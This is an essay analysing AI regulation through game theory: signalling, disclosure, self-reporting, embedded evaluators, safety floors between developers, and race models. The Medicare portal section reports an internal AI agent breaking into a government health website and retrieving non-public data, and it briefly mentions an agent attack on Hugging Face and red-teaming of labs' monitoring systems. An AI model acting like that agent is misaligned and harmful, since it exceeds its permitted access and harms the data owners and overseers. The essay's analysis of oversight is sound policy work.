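Suppose the lab can first take an action that the regulator sees, and the regulator will be Flexible only if the lab takes it. A Flexible regulator raises the careful lab's payoff from 2 to 4 and the careless lab's from 2 to 5. The action separates the two types if the action itself takes at most 2 from the careful lab's payoff and at least 3 from the careless lab's, because then only the careful lab is willing to take it.

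An action that costs both types the same cannot meet these conditions. If it costs 1, both types take it and the regulator learns nothing. If it costs 2.5, only the careless lab would find it worthwhile. A lab that gave a large fixed sum to charity to prove its good intentions might therefore convince the regulator that it is careless.

These conditions are stricter than those in Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, the standard example of costly signalling. In Spence's model, employers offer the same higher wage to anyone with enough schooling, so schooling can separate able workers from less able ones as long as it is harder for the less able. Here the careless lab has more to gain than the careful lab, so the signal has to lower its payoff by at least 1 more than it lowers the careful lab's.

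Delaying a release might separate careful labs from careless ones. Suppose a careful lab loses 0.5 for each week of extra testing and a careless lab loses 0.8, because only the careless lab is racing a rival. Over a four-week delay, they lose 2 and 3.2 respectively. If the careless lab's weekly loss were less than one and a half times the careful lab's, no length of delay would separate them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that the company has made sacrifices of this kind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Even if Amodei's claim is accurate, a regulator would still have to ask whether a careless lab would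 have lost more by making the same choices.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. In the two-type game, both types of lab want the regulator to be Flexible, so a lab's claim to be careful is as uninformative as its promise of openness in Game 1.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can convey information when what the speaker wants depends on what it knows. Suppose a lab knows how risky its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regulator thinks every value equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of oversight, measured on the same scale, to equal the risk. The lab wants it to be 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the level it wants.

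The regulator can't believe an exact figure, because a lab with a risk of 0.6 would then report 0.5, but it can believe a rough one. Suppose the lab says only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The regulator responds to "below" with a strictness of 0.35 and to "above" with 0.85, the averages of the two ranges. A lab with a risk of exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Labs with less risky models prefer 0.35 and truthfully say "below", and labs with riskier models prefer 0.85 and truthfully say "above".

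When the two sides' ideals differ by 0.1, the lab's messages can distinguish at most two categories. A gap of 0.05 allows up to three, and with a gap of 0.25 or more the messages convey no information. For any gap, there is also an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything the lab says.

In this game, unlike the two-type game, a lab with a very risky model wants fairly strict oversight. Some labs may want this, for example to get government help protecting a dangerous model from theft. A lab that wants as little oversight as possible, whatever its model can do, has no reason to be truthful.

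### Disclosure that the regulator can check

A lab often has evidence that it can withhold but not easily fake, such as logs or test results that others can reproduce. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a regulator can then learn something from a lab's silence, even if every lab wants the regulator to think well of it.

Suppose a model's risk is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, and every lab wants the regulator to think its risk is low. If all labs stayed silent, the regulator would assume a risk of 3, so labs with a risk of 1 or 2 would do better to publish their results. The average among the silent labs would then be 4, so a lab with a risk of 3 would publish too. That would raise the average to 4.5, and a lab with a risk of 4 would also publish. The regulator can conclude that any lab still silent has a risk of 5. Similarly, in the two-type game,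 if a careful lab can prove its type while giving up less than 2 in payoff, the regulator can treat silence as a sign of carelessness.

The argument requires the regulator to know that the lab has evidence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that bad results can stay hidden if it doesn't. Suppose half of all labs have run no test. A silent lab may be hiding a bad result or have nothing to show, and in equilibrium the regulator assumes it has a risk of about 3.4. Labs with a risk of 4 or 5 do better to stay silent and pass for untested ones. A duty to run tests therefore makes silence more informative, even if the law doesn't require labs to publish the results. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty for models with systemic risk.

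Regulators would also have to be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory with a laboratory experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Participants who had bad results often withheld them, and the participants they could have reported to weren't sceptical enough when they heard nothing.

Labs also have a good reason to withhold some evidence, because it would help competitors or attackers. A trusted third party can review that evidence privately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers who trust METR therefore have less reason to worry about what was redacted.

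Regulators have to take more on trust when the lab decides what the third party may reveal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models but approved which non-public information it could disclose. A reader can't tell whether a company withheld something because it was secret or because it was embarrassing.

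### Self-reporting with reduced penalties

A lab that has broken a rule will not report it if it expects the full penalty. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a regulator can offer a discount for confessing without weakening deterrence much. Suppose the fine is €10 million and the regulator finds one violation in five. A lab that breaks the rule and stays silent pays €2 million on average. If the regulator charges €1.9 million for a confession, the lab does better to confess, and breaking the rule costs almost as much as before. The regulator saves the cost of investigating labs that confess, and repairs can start sooner.

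A much larger discount would weaken deterrence, because a firm could plan to break the rule and then confess. The regulator must also keep investigating firms that don't confess, although it has little reason to once it expects every violator to come forward. The same commitment problem arose with announced audit rates.

For a frontier lab, bad publicity may matter more than the fine. Suppose a lab would lose €20 million in business if the public learned of a violation, whether the lab confessed or was caught. If it stays silent, it has a one-in-five chance of losing €30 million, the lost business plus a €10 million fine, for an average loss of €6 million. If it confesses publicly, it loses at least €20 million even if the regulator waives the whole fine. The regulator would have to catch two violations in three before the waiver made confession worthwhile. It could instead keep confessions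 confidential, which would restore the incentive to confess but leave customers unaware of the violations.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered discounts of this kind since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, as revised in 2000, it waives the punitive part of the fine for a firm that finds a violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. If a firm meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance, the EPA cuts that part of the fine by 75%. The EPA can still recover what the firm gained by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

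In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short asked whether self-reporting identifies firms that police themselves well. They found that regulators shifted inspections away from facilities that had reported violations under the policy. Those facilities then improved their legal compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that the reduced scrutiny was justified. Some may have been planning to improve anyway, but a regulator looking for a signal needs to know only that firms that report tend to behave better.

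Other research on the same policy is less encouraging. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations firms reported were typically minor. A careless firm can easily admit to late paperwork, so reporting minor violations is weak evidence that a firm is careful. In an earlier study, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure. Leniency seems to work best on firms that think the regulator might otherwise discover their violations.

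### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

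OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

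OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI later told a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

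For up to 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. That reflects badly on its monitoring but is weak evidence about its candour. For at least 29 days it knew and did not tell the agency, which is longer than the EPA's 21 days. It is also longer than the 15 days for serious security incidents in a legal framework that Anthropic has proposed, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

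Services Australia could learn nothing from OpenAI's silence over the summer, because it had not noticed the break-in and had no reason to expect a report. Once OpenAI gave it the details, the agency could check them on its own server. Both features match Dye's version of the model.

A lab that hid everything it could would not have sent the email, since the Australian systems had failed to detect the agent. OpenAI may have expected the story to come out anyway after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public in July, or it may have thought it owed the agency a warning. Its conduct does not fit either type of lab neatly. OpenAI was slow to write and sent the email to a public inbox, as a company might if it treated a break-in by its own agent like any other software bug.

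Governments also like to control disclosure. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The affair has since strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A lab deciding whether to admit to a similar breach will notice that OpenAI's admission led to a parliamentary inquiry and possibly a new law, and that OpenAI might have faced no consequences if it had stayed silent.

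### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside experts who work inside a lab could learn of such incidents without waiting for the company to disclose them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that his plan began with "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, who would check whether a lab follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

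Whether this is a credible signal depends on whether access costs a careless lab more than a careful one. Let k be the cost of hosting evaluators. Let L be what the lab loses if they report a serious failing, d the chance that they report one at a careless lab, and e the chance that they wrongly report one at a careful lab. Access separates the types if

k + eL ≤ 2 and k + dL ≥ 3.

Subtracting one condition from the other gives (d − e)L ≥ 1. Suppose k is 1, L is 10, d is 30% and e is 5%. The expected loss from access is then 1.5 for the careful lab and 4 for the careless lab, so only the careful lab accepts. If the lab can block damaging reports and L falls to 1, the expected losses are 1.05 and 1.3, and both labs accept. If L stays at 10 but limits on access cut d to 10%, the expected losses are 1.5 and 2, and both accept.

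The hosting cost k does not separate the two types of lab if it is the same for both. In an older forum discussion, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, one participant recalls how hard it was to keep a model available to METR while Anthropic was overhauling its systems. A careless lab would have had much the same trouble, so the signal has to come from what the evaluators can find and publish.

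The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that anonymous sources told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

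Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a much narrower role.

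OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
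| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and results on internal-only models stay private |

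METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to meeting the condition. Wide access raises d, and the lack of a veto protects L. At SecureBio's level of access, a careless lab would risk very little.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. METR will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The main audience for the fourth assessor, Goodfire, is OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet the pledge.

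Some of the limits on assessors apply exactly where a failing might turn up. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, even though the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

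An evaluator with little time may also miss most of what a careless lab has done, which lowers d. Mother Jones reports that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or incomplete.

Evaluators also find problems at labs that are trying to be careful. METR reports that its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems early in 2026, and that a similar exercise took place at OpenAI later in the year. Both exercises turned up new vulnerabilities. If customers and regulators punished every such finding, e would be nearly as high as d and they would learn little from access. They need to base their response on how serious a flaw is and how quickly the lab fixes it.

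OpenAI's narrower terms do not prove that it is the careless type. California has sued the company and cites 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such a lawsuit has legal reasons to restrict staff interviews, even if it is now careful. Hosting evaluators does not prove that a lab is careful either, because both companies had already agreed to outside assessment under the White House accord, which OpenAI cites as one reason for its programme.

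Access can be useful even if it doesn't reveal the lab's type. Suppose the evaluators look mainly at what the lab does after they arrive. With a Flexible regulator, a careless lab that hosts them gets 5 − k − dL from being Minimal and 4 − k − eL from being Open. It does better to be Open if (d − e)L ≥ 1, the same threshold as before. With k at 1, L at 10, d at 30% and e at 5%, a lab that hosts evaluators gets 2.5 from being Open and 1 from being Minimal, while a lab that refuses them gets 2. The careless lab therefore lets them in and behaves like a careful one, and the regulator gets its payoff of 4 without knowing the lab's type.

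The labs also choose their own evaluators, and a careless lab would look for one with a low d. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed legal framework would reduce this "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Until a law does so, the evaluators' best protection may be the right to disclose the limits on their evaluations. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it declined. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Readers will then at least know that OpenAI had something to withhold, which Services Australia had no way of knowing in August.

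## One regulator and several developers

Labs have to watch one another as well as their regulator. A lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A company that builds products on a lab's model may do less safety work if it expects the lab to do it. A rule for one of these companies therefore also changes what the others do, which sometimes defeats the rule's purpose.

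### A general developer and a specialist

Many AI products pass through two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a four-step game to model how safety rules affect such a pair.

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies.
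2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The general developer brings the model to a safety level x.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level y, which can't be lower than x.

Either company can drop out, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of what it adds. Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the companies share it equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. The payoffs are then

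- y − x² for the general developer, and
- y − (y − x)² for the specialist.

Without regulation, the specialist earns 1 for each unit of safety it adds, and its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops after adding 0.5. The general developer can foresee this. If it adds x, it expects final safety of x + 0.5 and a payoff of x + 0.5 − x², which is highest when x is 0.5. Final safety is therefore 1, and each company gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

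Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to reach a safety level of 0.8. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lowers its safety from 1 to 0.8 because it changes what happens if the general developer invests nothing. The specialist must then reach 0.8 by itself instead of stopping at 0.5. This costs it 0.64 and leaves it with 0.16, which is still better than dropping out. The general developer gets 0.8 without spending anything, more than the 0.75 it got by investing, so it invests nothing.

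Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and with these numbers it happens for any floor between 0.75 and 1. A general developer that invests nothing gets a payoff equal to the floor, so if the floor is below 0.75, the developer does better by continuing to invest 0.5. A floor of 1 or above prevents safety from falling.

If the regulator instead sets a floor of 1 for the general developer and 2 for the specialist, the general developer invests exactly 1, because anything more would only save the specialist money. The specialist adds another 1. Safety doubles, and each company earns 1 instead of 0.75, because it receives 2 in revenue and spends 1.

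### Why the companies need the rule

The companies could have chosen these levels without a regulator. The table shows why they didn't, with the general developer's payoff first.

| | Specialist adds 0.5 | Specialist adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| General developer invests 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.25, 0.5 |
| General developer invests 1 | 0.5, 1.25 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the revenue, so it does better to add 0.5 whatever the other does. If the general developer invested 1 in return for a promise from the specialist, the specialist would break it and earn 1.25. The two floors work as a commitment device because they prevent either company from going back on its part. Each would pay up to 0.25 for the rule, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

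It matters who has to meet the floor as well as how high it is. The next table applies the same formulas to several rules.

| Floor | General developer invests | Final safety | General developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 on the specialist | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 2 on the specialist | 0.59 | 2 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 1 on the general developer | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
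| 1 and 2 on the two companies | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety to 2, but the general developer then invests just enough to stop the specialist from dropping out and keeps all the profit. A floor on the general developer alone raises safety to 1.5 at that developer's expense.

The EU is roughly in this last position. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are in force, but the Omnibus postponed its duties for high-risk systems. In the model, regulating the general developer first can't backfire unless the minimum safety level is so high that the developer drops out. The comparison is loose because many of the Act's duties require evaluation and reporting rather than a minimum level of safety.

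### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs have this form and both companies get some of the revenue, there is a floor on the specialist, somewhat below the unregulated level of safety, that makes the product less safe. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the general developer gets more of the revenue.

They also prove that both companies gain if the regulator sets the general developer's floor slightly above what it would invest without regulation, and sets the specialist's floor above the unregulated safety level by twice as much. In the example, if the first increase is ε, each company gains ε − ε². The gain is largest when ε is 0.5, with floors of 1 and 2. It falls to zero at floors of 1.5 and 3, and both companies drop out above 2 and 4.

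A second version of the model adds the product's performance, which also earns revenue. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 such games on a computer and found both effects again. Floors backfired when they were just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist. The floors that benefited both companies fell on them about equally. In another example, with one general developer and three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists made the products less safe in two of the three markets. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the general developer prevented this.

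These results come from a theoretical model, and nobody has yet shown that a real safety rule backfired in this way. The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that every company obeys the law, and that the specialist can only add safety, although in practice adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. When Laufer and colleagues say that a rule benefits everyone, they count the companies' profits and the level of safety, but not the harm an unsafe product does to outsiders.

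### When the price depends on safety

A model with more detailed bargaining doesn't produce backfiring. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. These could be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot and lose money when it gives customers bad legal advice. The provider first invests an amount n in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm adds an investment of its own, k, and the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

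a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the size of the avoidable safety costs. The exponent β measures how quickly investment reduces those costs. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general safety work carries over to the firm's own use.

Each firm has a target for the total, k + n^ρ, and makes up the difference between that target and the provider's contribution. The target is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of the firm's safety investment and A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to a fall in its costs.

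The firms' target is higher than the one that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm that cuts its costs also takes customers from its rivals. If there are m firms and γ measures how similar their products are, each firm values lower costs (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as highly as the industry does. With four firms and γ = 0.5, this ratio is 2. If β = 1, the firms' target is then about 41% higher than the one that maximises total profit.

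The provider may instead invest too little in safety, because it keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose it gets half of the gains in each negotiation and charges by subscription, and ρ is 0.5. Then n, including the model's initial level of safety, is a quarter of the level that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still invest something themselves. The firms would be willing to pay jointly for more, but each negotiates separately, and none wants to pay for a benefit its rivals will share.

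In this case, the firms make up for the provider's low investment, so the products are no less safe. But safety is more expensive, because every firm has to do work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the firms have stopped investing, the provider's choice determines how safe the products are.

Tsoy finds that a minimum standard never lowers total safety investment, as long as the companies stay in the market. A standard for the firms changes nothing if it is below their target. If it is above the target, the firms invest more and the provider doesn't invest less. A standard for the provider may lead the firms to cut back, but never by enough to lower the total. A moderate standard for the provider can also raise the industry's profits by correcting the provider's tendency to invest too little. Very strict standards may lead firms to stop using the model or the provider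 to leave the market.

If the law moves part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider passes it on through higher fees, and nobody's investment changes. A new liability gives companies another reason to invest in safety, but it also makes the business less profitable, which discourages that investment.

Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to the simpler cost function in Laufer's model and to its less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer's model, the companies divide the revenue before the general developer invests, so the general developer loses little by leaving safety work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the general developer negotiates after it has invested, and a specialist that still has a lot of safety work to do can't pay as much. Backfiring should therefore be most likely where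 the specialist pays a fixed share or a standard price that doesn't depend on how safe the model is. A regulator could check the payment terms by reading the contracts.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the downstream firms are all alike, that AI doesn't transform their industry and that enforcement is perfect. Firms in the model invest "too much" in safety when judged by their own profits, which would be a poor reason to relax a rule that protects other people. According to an appendix, competition between several providers would lower fees without changing safety investment. But unlike frontier labs, those providers don't race to release their models first.

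### The mathematics of a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play such a race. Each player represents a company and chooses every round between Safe, which moves the company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moves it forward one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

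In each round, the players get 1 each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and players who tie share it. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

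Fernández Domingos and Han first analyze the case where each player must either always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. The table shows a player's average payoff.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p) | (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p) |

Both players being safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), that is, if p is at least about 0.515. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, that is, if p is at most about 0.921. Between these values of p, both outcomes are equilibria. If p is above about 0.132, both players do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

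One race can therefore be any of four kinds of game, depending on the risk.

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both unsafe | Both players also prefer this outcome |
| 13% to 51% | Both unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 52% to 92% | Both safe, or both unsafe | Coordination problem |
| Above 92% | Both safe | Safety is best whatever the rival does |

In the coordination range, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player should choose Safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At a maximum risk of 90%, that threshold falls to 3%. The risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the less risky choice for a player unsure of its rival, switches from unsafe to safe at a maximum risk of about 66%.

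Suppose one lab thinks the risk is 40% and another thinks it is 60%. The first is in a prisoner's dilemma by its own estimate, so it will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer to be safe if the first were, but it will also race if it knows the first lab's estimate.

The two-strategy version leaves out players who respond to each other. Once they are included, always being safe is no longer an equilibrium policy. A player facing a rival that is always safe can choose Unsafe once, then copy the rival's previous move, which is always Safe, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this player has a 10% chance of a setback, so its expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59.

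Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the only equilibria lead to unsafe play throughout. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other. So a player willing to be safe still needs a way to respond to an unsafe rival.

### What people did in the race

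Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each 100 points were worth £2. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices.

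The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Under the two-strategy version, we would expect a large difference, because the confidence a player needs to choose Safe falls from 68% to 3%.

People chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. But the researchers added this group later, and about 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference in behaviour was significant in simple comparisons but not in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

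The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This finding was exploratory, and the researchers had not predicted it. In the type of regression they had registered in advance, the estimate was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this association was significant in only one of two similar regressions. In the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead more likely to choose it again.

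The experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition, because every player had a rival. Its setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, while a lab's mistake may hurt many others. The results give some reason to think a lab's caution depends on what its rivals do, but they don't show which kind of game the labs are in, because people often copy each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as well as in coordination games.

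### Voluntary commitments with penalties

If a regulator doesn't know how risky a race is, it may forbid risks that are worth taking. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose letting companies decide whether to make binding safety commitments. Their model closely resembles the one in the experiment. Safe development costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe development is free and proceeds at a higher speed, s. Companies that reach the goal share a large prize, but a company that has ignored safety throughout loses everything with probability r.

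Companies in this model imitate others that do well, so successful strategies spread. When the race is short and the prize is much larger than earnings along the way, there are three possibilities.

- If r is below 1 − 1/s, companies take risks, and they do better than if all of them were safe.
- If r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they would do better if all were safe, but they still take risks.
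- If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), they choose to be safe.

For a speed of 1.5, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed only in the middle range, which contains both kinds of game discussed above. Comparing the prizes shows that the race in this range is a prisoner's dilemma when r is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. Between 67% and 78%, it is a coordination problem in which the unsafe equilibrium is risk-dominant.

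Penalizing all unsafe development helps in the middle range, but in the lowest range it stops companies from taking risks that benefit them. To target the penalty correctly, the regulator would have to know both the risk and the speed, which is hard when a technology is new. Han and colleagues propose an alternative.

1. Before the race, each company says whether it will commit to being safe. The agreement takes effect only if both do.
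2. A company that hasn't agreed may take risks without being punished.
3. If a company breaks the agreement, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

The payoffs from the experiment illustrate why this might work. At a maximum risk of 40%, two unsafe players get 40.8 each and two safe players get 59 each, but a player who is unsafe against a safe rival gets 73. A penalty of slightly more than 14 is enough to make both keep an agreement. Signing is then worthwhile as long as it costs each player less than 18.2. At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players get 61.2 each, so they wouldn't sign. A general ban on unsafe play would lower each player's payoff by 2.2.

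Signing also carries little risk, because the agreement doesn't bind a company until its rival has signed too. A company that would otherwise choose Safe only if it were at least 68% sure its rival would do the same can therefore sign without that confidence. If the race is a coordination problem, the agreement may need little more than a reliable way to check that both sides are keeping it.

Han and colleagues conclude that such commitments lead to good outcomes in all the short races they consider, and improve safety more than punishment alone does in the middle range. But the commitments have to be enforceable, because the model includes companies that sign and then take risks anyway. Without a penalty, these companies would exploit the ones that keep their word. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher down, so each company would prefer someone else to do it. This is a reason to give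 the job to an outside institution.

The freedom to refuse is harder to defend when other people bear the risk. In the example with a maximum risk of 10%, the two companies together gain 4.4 by not signing. If each setback also did 50 worth of damage to the public, the expected damage would be 10. The companies would still refuse to sign, and society would be worse off. In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster harms only the company that took the risk, so its conclusions apply better to failed products and lost investments than to the catastrophes that frontier safety rules are supposed to prevent.

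Existing voluntary schemes also differ from this one. The White House accord has no legal penalties, so it lacks the third step. The EU's code lacks the second step because companies that refuse to sign still have to obey the AI Act.

### Anthropic's revised pausing rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing more dangerous models, used to commit the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. A revision in February 2026 made pausing depend on Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

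The change makes sense for a lab that thinks a pause would let a less careful rival get ahead. In the race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who always plays safe against an unsafe rival gets 5.4, while the rival gets 48.6. A lab with a large lead loses less by pausing because it may still be ahead when it resumes.

But the rule would work badly if every lab adopted it. Only one lab at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so at most one would pause, and in a close race none would. Pauses would be least likely when competition was strongest, which is also when labs are most tempted to cut corners.

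A promise by Anthropic to pause if the other labs paused too would give rivals a reason to stop, because by stopping they could get Anthropic to stop as well. A rule based on Anthropic's lead does this only indirectly. A rival that slows down lengthens the lead, but it can't be sure that Anthropic will consider the lead long enough to pause.

The revision doesn't show whether Anthropic thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. In both, a lab loses by being the only one to pause. If it knew that its rivals had paused, it would pause too in a coordination problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep going to get ahead.

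### "Pacing the Frontier"

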